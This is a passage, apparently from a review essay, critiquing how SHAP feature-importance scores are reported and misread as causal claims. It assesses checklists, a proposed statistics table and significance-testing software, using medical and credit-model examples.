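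No item covers which claim the scores are meant to support. In populations A and B from the first section, two analysts with the same model $2x_1$ could give the same answers to all ten items, as long as their ninth answer doesn't involve retraining. Both could then write that $X_2$ adds nothing to $X_1$, which is true in A and false in B. An author might catch a causal misreading when answering the tenth item, because Sarpong and Commey include that among the known failures, but the author has to recognise that it applies. In their worked example, a credit model with 14 features, they mention only a correlation between two of the features. They also claim that the example has no sampling error, although it uses 1,000 reference records. Unless those are all the training records, another 1,000 would give somewhat different scores.

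Sarpong and Commey list three misreadings they have seen in published work: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. They treat all three as causal claims that only strong assumptions about the data-generating process could justify. That is right for the third, but the first two are claims about the model. Anyone can test the second by running the model with the feature one unit higher, and knowledge of the data-generating process could not replace that test.

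Other proposals would add more statistics. *φ-Table* (2025) would replace the ranking with a table that also reports direction, uncertainty, fidelity and stability. This would discourage people from reading much into near-ties, but the paper on staff attrition had already reported stability and still used the word "drivers".

Kim and colleagues offer software that tests SHAP values for statistical significance and reports the results in sentences. It needs the features and their SHAP values but not the recorded outcomes, so its p-values can't show that a feature is related to the outcome. Suppose a model has a meaningless coefficient of 0.01 for a feature with mean 0. Every patient with an above-average value then has a positive score, and a standard test on 20 such patients gives a p-value of about 0.000002, even if the feature is useless for prediction. The software also selects between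 10 and 20 important features by default, which is close to the habit that Kim and colleagues criticise. They intend it for early exploration, where it is safer.

Guidance for authors can be ambiguous. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* describes global SHAP values as "population-level feature importance". That could mean the average size of a feature's contributions to the model's predictions across a population, which is what the software calculates, or the feature's importance for the outcome in that population.

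*Position* (2026), a position paper on scientific discovery, addresses the problem more directly. It proposes that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should state their assumptions, report which other mechanisms also fit the data, and run a test that can distinguish between them, such as an intervention. For creatinine, the hospital would have to report both that creatinine itself may harm patients and that it may only reflect failing kidneys. The rule would not catch every paper, because authors who write "risk factor" can deny claiming a mechanism.

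Romo and colleagues recommend that researchers begin by defining the research question. One more checklist item could enforce this by requiring researchers to write their conclusion as a full sentence, name the function it is about, and state a finding that would refute it. The *Helicobacter* paper would then have had to specify whether "protective factor" meant that a feature lowers the model's prediction, that infection is rarer among people with high values of the feature, or that raising it would prevent infection. The first claim could have been tested by running the model and the second by checking the study's own records, but the third would have needed a different study.
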